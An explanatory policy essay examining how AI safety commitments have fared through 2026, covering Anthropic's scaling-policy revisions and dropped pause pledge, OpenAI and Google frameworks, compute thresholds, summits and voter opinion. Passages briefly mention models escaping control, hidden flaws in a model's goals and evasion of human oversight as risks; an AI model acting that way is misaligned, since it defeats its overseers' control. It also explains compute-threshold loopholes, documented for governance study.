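| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Key material on tests and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
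| Outside review | Experts test the safeguards | Experts comment on the company's reports | A published review, required in some cases |
| Officer responsible for the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause commitment. If Anthropic is about to have a model that dramatically speeds up research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, it will make a serious effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

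These terms don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together in AI development and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to wait. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to be sure.

The additions are substantial. A risk report must describe the dangers of all the company's public models, and of internal models that are significantly more dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is a group of outsiders without a financial stake in the company. Either body can therefore block the company when it is most tempted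 to go ahead. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and say whether it has met them. The goals aren't binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Outside experts must publish a review of a risk report if the report covers a model that dramatically speeds up research and the report's public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

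### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In April it wrote that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it, and gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and request extra reviews. Both changes were modest improvements, although the first only stated a freedom that Anthropic would have had under any policy.

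The changes to the thresholds are harder to judge. In February, the threshold for the most serious biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could significantly help a well-resourced team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Since May, the threshold has been harder to reach in one respect, because the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would need, but easier in another, because the damage only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19.

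In July Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research, according to the notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. To meet it, AI progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over a long period without such help. Anthropic must also expect the trend to lead to even faster progress. AI tools that only kept progress steady while everything else slowed down would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without them. The same revision cut the number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, but Anthropic also promised to disclose each redaction in the public version.

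Early evidence suggests that the new duties are producing some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes some uncomfortable judgements, among them that catastrophic harm from a severe hidden flaw in a model's goals is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

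METR reviewed the part of that report about AI research, with access to the unredacted text. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had written that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Under the earlier policies, outsiders probably could not have learned how close the company was to its own threshold.

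*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary company commitments the weakest of them. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what a company does, can make it justify itself before a competent body, and can impose consequences. Version 3.0 clearly improves the first, partly achieves the second, and does nothing for the third. METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

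### The company's case for dropping the pledge

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that its original plan had partly failed. It had expected clear danger thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous and federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, and that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

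How much a lone pause achieves depends on the danger. If five companies have equally capable models and a terrorist could get the same help from any of them, one company's pause achieves almost nothing, because the terrorist can use another model. But if each of the five models has an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, one company's pause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 9.6% to 7.8%. The pause then removes most of the risk that the company itself was adding.

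However, if the pause encouraged the other four to hurry, raising each one's chance from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument depends on how rivals would react, and the company offers little evidence about that. In February it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence suggests that rivals might follow a good example. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff. Amodei adds that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, which supports Anthropic's worry about falling behind. But copying a framework requires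 much less sacrifice than copying a pause, so this history is only weak evidence of what rivals would do if Anthropic paused.

The complaint about ambiguous thresholds is well founded. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after newer models had come out. The automated research threshold has also been hard to apply, since Anthropic redefined it twice in 2026 and still disagreed with METR about how much AI progress had sped up.

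But this ambiguity doesn't justify dropping the pause. Under the 2025 version, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The company says that it took this precaution and that the ASL-3 safeguards proved affordable. The ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but Anthropic could still protect its own models.

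The difficulty of meeting the next level of safeguards is a better explanation. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If so, the old policy could eventually have led to a pause of unknown length. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders can respond more easily when a company openly weakens a pledge than when it keeps the wording but reinterprets it to require less.

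Anthropic's point about politics, one of its reasons for dropping the pledge, quickly became outdated. By September 2026 the US government had taken models off the market, set up a review scheme and signed a pact with six companies. Anthropic has not restored the pledge.

### What critics say

Critics object that Anthropic and its staff had presented the policy as binding, so outsiders had good reason to rely on it. The documents largely support the critics. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

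From the start, the policy allowed Anthropic's board to amend it after consulting the trust. But it also stated that most changes would be incremental and that a substantial loosening was for an extreme emergency. Commercial competition and an unhelpful government are ordinary conditions, and Anthropic could have foreseen both in 2023. Meanwhile, the company benefited from its reputation for caution. Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't name the pause, but it was the company's most distinctive practice.

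Anthropic's old policy constrained the company as long as the required safeguards were not too burdensome, so the charge that a pledge dropped under pressure was never a constraint goes too far. To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the standard into effect in May 2025. Some other companies then built similar filters.

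The timing of the changes gives the critics stronger support. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance about two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, which is when the promise would have mattered. It narrowed the list of insider threats in the same month that it had to meet the security standard. In February 2026, it removed the pause commitment, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

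Less than nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for automated research, Zinner reports. Meeting the nearest equivalent threshold in the 2025 policy would have required security against theft by states. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to research projects, record-keeping and more reports.

This doesn't prove that the old policy would have forced a pause in November. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build, and a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two versions also define the threshold differently. Still, a company rewriting a promise three times, each time shortly before the promise would have become hard to keep, is what one would expect if only undemanding gains last. Anthropic's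 change of course also resembles time inconsistency, since the company could have been sincere in 2023.

### A pause without a pledge

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on security. Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with the company's progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The appendix on competitors does not seem to have required the delay. The decision counts against the view that Anthropic will never hold back now that the pledge is gone. It also weakens the company's argument that it is pointless for one company to hold back alone, at least for short delays.

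Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay, while the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have found so short a delay reassuring and inexpensive. They might react very differently to a year's delay.

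The delay is also narrower than the old promise. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), whereas the 2023 policy also covered training. Delaying release protects the public from misuse, but it does much less about the danger described in the November filing, which comes from a model the company is already using to speed up its own research. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

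Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. This matters for the delay because a pause that depends on the chief executive's judgement is only as good as that judgement. Outsiders can't predict what would trigger another pause, and if none came, they couldn't show that Anthropic had broken its word.

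### OpenAI and Google

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to work on making sure that AI much smarter than people would do what people intended. It set up a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

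The 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI kept the promise, the promised share of its total would fall as the company added more. If its computing power increased tenfold, the share would be 2%. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still say that it is on schedule. Without published accounts of how it uses its computing power, nobody outside the company can check.

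OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, dates from December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is better than changing the requirements silently, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

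In June 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular use. In a post explaining the change, two senior executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

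Unlike Anthropic's pause, this pledge was an absolute ban on work Google could have been paid to do from the first day. It lasted more than six and a half years, possibly because employees had fought for it and were ready to protest again. Google dropped it when military work had become more attractive to the whole industry and the company's leaders saw AI as a contest between countries. Nobody outside Google could stop the change.

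Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, covers dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In September 2025 the company extended it to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But Google had already said in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

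By early 2026 all three companies had reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's were weaker. A single developer with weak safeguards could therefore give all three a reason to relax theirs, and each would decide separately how far to go. The September 2026 pact did not set a common limit.

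## Standards, norms and shared knowledge that no single government controls

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, and President Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature. No single company or government can cancel a definition that several legislatures have copied or a practice that many companies share. These gains have no repeal date to look up, so the best evidence of whether one has survived is which companies still follow the practice and which legal texts reuse the wording. Such gains have survived repeal fairly well, but they have held up less well against gradual weakening. Copied texts also often lack the force of the original, even when they keep its wording.

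### The threshold that outlived its order

Biden's 2023 order covered models trained with a "quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The same phrase appears in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a Republican introduced eighteen months after Trump revoked the order. (The printed bill turns the number into "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations, but the meaning is clear.)

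California legislators used the figure in SB 1047 in 2024, while the order was still in force, and again in SB 53. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all use the order's number. A 2025 federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also used it, as did the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act.

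The number survived partly because others had already copied it before Trump cancelled the order. Copying is also easy, and companies prefer one definition to several. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

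Another reason is that the same people worked on many of the texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they share a core of published safety frameworks, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It attributes this mainly to overlapping groups of experts, campaigners and companies. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This overlap makes the ideas hard to eliminate, but it also means that the agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence that the ideas are right than it would be if they had been written independently.

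The 10^26 threshold only defines who is covered, and the duties attached to it have changed. Under the order, a company above the threshold had to tell the federal government about its training plans and test results. Under the state laws, it mainly has to publish documents and report incidents. Keeping the threshold has therefore not preserved the federal government's way of learning about a dangerous model while it is still in training.

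### Europe's lower figure

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American order's 10^26, although CSIS says the order was a benchmark for the European negotiators. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so these estimates probably miss some models.

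Both thresholds will cover many more models as computing power grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. A moving threshold that covered models within a factor of ten of the largest one would include a roughly stable number each year, about 15. But it could stop covering models that are still dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a larger one.

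The texts differ most in how officials can change the number:

| Text | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | 10^26 | The Commerce Department could redefine it; Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission can amend it, and can designate individual models below it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature must amend it, with yearly advice from a state agency |
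| 2025 federal bill | 10^26 | The Energy Secretary could propose a change, but Congress would have to approve it |
| June 2026 federal draft | 10^26 | The federal testing centre would make yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | The Commerce Department could raise it; lowering it would take a new law |

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This is close to the flexible design that Winter and Bullock recommend, but the threshold hasn't changed. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Bengio also supported a revision. About eight months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold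 a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold soon.

The power to update a rule doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, and the pressure to use it may come mostly from companies that want to escape the rule. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its threshold, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

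In October 2026, however, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If he described the bill correctly, the European figure has begun to spread too.

### How the threshold loses its meaning

Training compute was a good proxy for danger when a model's abilities came almost entirely from one very large training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three other ways models now gain abilities. Developers can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times (inference scaling), connect it to tools and memory so that it works as an agent, or compress a large model's abilities into a small one that runs on consumer hardware.

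Inference scaling is a problem for the threshold because a developer may be able to make up for less training compute by running a smaller model more times. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that developers usually train on an amount of data proportional to the model's size. Training compute is then proportional to the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to produce each word is proportional only to its size. A model trained with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 is therefore about ten times smaller and needs about a tenth of the compute to run. With the compute the large model uses for one answer, a developer could run the small model ten times. If those ten attempts are as good as one from the large model, the developer has matched a covered model while staying a hundred times below the threshold.

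They often won't be as good. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more attempts or longer reasoning add nothing. Giving 100,000 times as much computing power per question to a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, might waste most of that power. Getting past a plateau takes research and usually further training.

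The newer rules do count that further training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws add computation from fine-tuning and other modifications to the original total, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models. So legislators who copied the 2023 order's compute threshold also fixed part of it, which they couldn't have done by just keeping the order in force.

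Compute thresholds have other gaps. Model expansion, or growing a large model from a smaller trained one, can save 20–76% of the computation, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. At 76%, a model that would normally need 10^26 operations needs only 2.4 × 10^25. An early version of New York's law also covered models distilled from larger ones, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but legislators removed the clause.

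*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from heavy computation during use. None of the three state laws does this. Ansari would go further and regulate use itself, for example by having cloud companies check who their customers are. He rated twenty such mechanisms and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he thought none was adequate against a capable state running its own models. The ratings are mostly his alone, though a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five.

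If several countries write the same rule into law, it can survive a hostile government in one of them. A change in technology can still make every version outdated at once.

### NIST's risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, though a law directed NIST to write it. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Congress assigned the task in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term. NIST published the framework two years later, under Biden. It describes how an organisation can assign responsibility for an AI system's risks and identify, measure and deal with them.

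In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The committee's January 2026 account mentions steps agencies had taken on several of the plan's other recommendations, but none on this one.

The requested edits would matter little for catastrophic risk, because the basic procedure would stay. More importantly, they show that a government can rewrite the framework for its own purposes without asking Congress, because the 2020 Act requires a framework to exist but lets officials decide what is in it.

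The edits could also affect state law and private contracts. A 2025 Texas law helps a company defend itself if it discovers a violation through its own review and substantially follows the "most recent version" of NIST's companion guide on generative AI, or another recognised framework. If NIST weakened the guide, it would also weaken what a company must do to use this defence, without a vote in Texas. Colorado's 2024 law offered a similar defence based on NIST's main framework, but legislators replaced that law before anyone could use it. Private contracts can avoid the problem by naming a particular edition. A supplier that has promised to follow the 2023 text must do so whatever NIST publishes later. Nobody seems to have counted how many contracts refer to the framework, so its use in contracts may be widespread or rare.

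SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are linked to standards more loosely, by requiring large developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry practice. This gives the standards some legal weight but leaves companies a lot of freedom to choose among them.

### Publishing safety documents

Two leading companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2023, and METR counted twelve in March 2025. Over the same period, outsiders came to expect a system card with every major release.

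In 2025 some companies fell short of that expectation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later, after safety researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised its absence. The criticism suggests that people still expected companies to publish these cards, but one published six weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

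Newer developers adopted written safety policies more readily than safety testing. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Those three had the oldest frameworks. The other four included xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

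Voluntary practice was becoming less reliable when SB 53 made part of the norm a legal duty in January 2026. A delay like Google's or xAI's in 2025 could now lead to a fine. The norm probably made the law easier to pass, because the largest companies could hardly call a duty unworkable after carrying it out for two years.

### Outside testers

Legislators have been less willing to require outside testing of models before release, which is a more demanding practice. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

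The idea of mandatory independent audits came back within a year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, proposed later that month, would require yearly audits of large developers nationwide by auditors with no financial interest in the company. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. The second exception could apply often while experts are scarce.

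SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the "kill switch", did less well than outside testing, and CSIS found it in none of the newer state bills. One possible reason is that government institutes and groups such as METR were already doing outside testing, companies had found it tolerable, and auditing firms could expect to earn money from it, while nobody had a comparable interest in shutdown duties.

Even so, a related idea has returned. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model for a limited time, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. These proposals would move the duty from the developer's engineers to government officials. The change matters because an official can order a shutdown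 only if somebody has made one technically possible.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International AI summits have continued, but their subject has changed. CSIS points to their names, which went from AI Safety Summit (Bletchley Park, Britain, 2023) to AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025) to AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, 2026). In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone treats the change between Bletchley and Paris as the best illustration of how quickly political interest can fade.

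| Summit | What governments' joint text said about severe risks | Major AI powers that signed or declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The United States, Britain and China signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or evasion of human oversight | The United States and Britain signed; China did not |
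| Paris, February 2025 | Gave severe risks little attention and concentrated on inclusion and sustainability | China signed; the United States and Britain declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Called for secure and trustworthy AI, with the emphasis on access and economic benefits | The United States and China signed |

The list of signatories is a poor measure of success. The United States and China signed the same text again in New Delhi, but it required very little of either. China did not sign the Seoul text, which was the most specific about danger. A refusal to sign also does not always show indifference to risk. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

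The summits still take place, but their purpose has largely changed. The scientific assessment commissioned at the Bletchley summit, which covers what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it might be, has changed much less. Bengio has chaired it throughout. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and a second in February 2026. Governments disagreed at each summit about what to do, but they still had a common description of the risks.

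The report may have lasted because it recommends no particular policy, so a government can support it without taking on any obligation. That also limits its effect. The report still depends partly on one government, because Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat. If Britain stopped funding it, the published editions would remain available, but the next one would need a new host.

### Methods and the people who can use them

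Published knowledge is the one gain that nobody can repeal. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Universities and companies could keep using it if the institute closed. People can also keep using published test methods, old editions of the NIST framework and the wording of failed bills. SB 1047 never became law, but people drafting later bills could learn from its text and the objections to it.

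Whittlestone's advice makes use of this. She argues that when governments lose interest in AI safety, people should prepare proposals for when interest returns, perhaps after an accident. Keeping a finished draft takes almost no effort, whereas writing one from nothing may take years. The notice can be short, as with the June 2026 order, which Trump signed less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that officials had to consult NIST when designing the order's hacking benchmark. They could do so quickly only because NIST still had people who knew how to test models.

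Written testing methods are often easier to preserve than the skill needed to use them. A tester has to judge whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because nobody asked it in the right way, and much of that skill comes from practice with unreleased models. Suppose a hypothetical institute has 20 experienced testers, a quarter of them leave each year, and a hiring freeze prevents replacements. After three years, about eight remain, and the institute can test fewer than half as many models as before, even though it still has all its manuals.

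Testers who leave for a company's safety team or an auditing firm may still benefit the public, though a government has less access to what they learn. If they move to unrelated work, their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Tests soon go out of date too, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A public test can also leak into training data, so that a model scores well because it has seen the answers. Even with a licence to copy the old tests, people need funding to keep writing new ones.

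## Surveys, elections and practitioners' judgements

A government or company has less reason to drop a safety measure if voters, customers or staff would punish it for doing so. Polls show that most Americans want a cautious approach to AI. There is much less evidence that they notice when somebody weakens a safeguard, or that they would change their vote over it.

### Broad support, low priority

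The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% against 54%). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

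Other polls from 2026 found similar majorities. In January, 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, even with 16% unsure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

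A few weeks after AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties, YouGov found a gap of five points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thinking AI was advancing too quickly. The two organisations worded their questions differently and recruit people in different ways, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Republicans changed their minds over the summer. But a growing gap would make safety measures less secure, because a change of government is more dangerous to a measure that only one party's voters want.

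Support for caution seems to hold up when people hear the main argument against it. In late 2025 Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage the risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. They agreed much less about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the January poll 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Someone who wants to abolish a federal safety rule can therefore appeal to people who worry about AI but distrust the government to regulate it.

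Neither party has much of a reputation to protect on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Most respondents (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, though the interviews ended the day before he signed his pact with six AI companies.

Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when they vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the November 2026 midterm elections that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners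 in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were a major factor for over half of voters.

These results are probably compatible, because a voter can name several major factors but only one main reason, and data centres are more of a local issue than a testing institute in Maryland. Even 1% of voters could decide a close race if they all wanted the same thing and knew which candidate had opposed it. But for most people concerned about AI, it is one worry among many, so a politician who quietly cuts a testing budget risks losing few of their votes.

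### Do people punish broken promises?

Experiments give a more direct answer, although the best-known one is about war. In a 2007 study by the political scientist Michael Tomz, American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to send troops to push back the invader but never sent them. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president was 33% in the first group and 49% in the second, so the empty threat raised disapproval by about 16 percentage points.

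Later work suggests that leaders can avoid some of this. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that people punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. Elin Naurin, Stuart Soroka and Niels Markwat found in 2019 that breaking an election promise hurt a government more than keeping one helped it. Both results are discouraging for AI pledges. A company may get little credit for honouring an expensive promise, and it can almost always point to something new if it drops one, as Anthropic did when it cited ambiguous danger thresholds and a changed political climate.

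There seems to be no published experiment on whether people punish an AI company or a government for abandoning a safety promise. Tomz's result is a poor substitute, mainly because everyone in his experiment knew about the broken threat. If a reversal raised disapproval by 16 points among people who heard about it, but only one person in twenty heard, disapproval in the whole population would rise by 0.8 points. Many of his participants also worried about their country's reputation, and few people worry about a software company's reputation in the same way.

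Another difference, more important for government policy, is that Tomz's president broke his own word, while a president who cancels a predecessor's order breaks no promise. Trump had told voters that he would repeal Biden's AI order, so keeping it would have broken his promise. Punishment for inconsistency may therefore help a pledge survive while the people who made it stay in charge, but after an election it can speed up a repeal.

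Companies have several audiences, and the general public is probably the least attentive. A customer may disapprove of a company and keep paying for its product. Investors and environmental raters did almost nothing to punish companies that missed their climate targets. Employees are better placed to punish a broken promise, since they hear about it early and are expensive to replace. Staff protests helped produce Google's ban on AI for weapons, though they didn't prevent its removal in 2025.

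A useful experiment would have people read about an AI company that never promised to pause, one that promised and kept its word, or one that promised and then backed out because of its rivals. It should measure whether they would cancel a subscription or support a stricter law, since disapproval alone does a company no harm. Including both machine learning engineers and the public would help show whose reaction a company has to worry about.

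### The November 2026 midterms

AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but data centres came up often. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres.

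This is real evidence that people will vote against something the AI industry wants, but only weak evidence that they would defend a law on frontier models. Residents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A county that bans a data centre doesn't stop a company from training the same model elsewhere. A developer might also win over many of these voters by paying for their electricity, without making its models any safer.

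The AI industry was divided over what it wanted from the elections. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. These political committees can spend unlimited money on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

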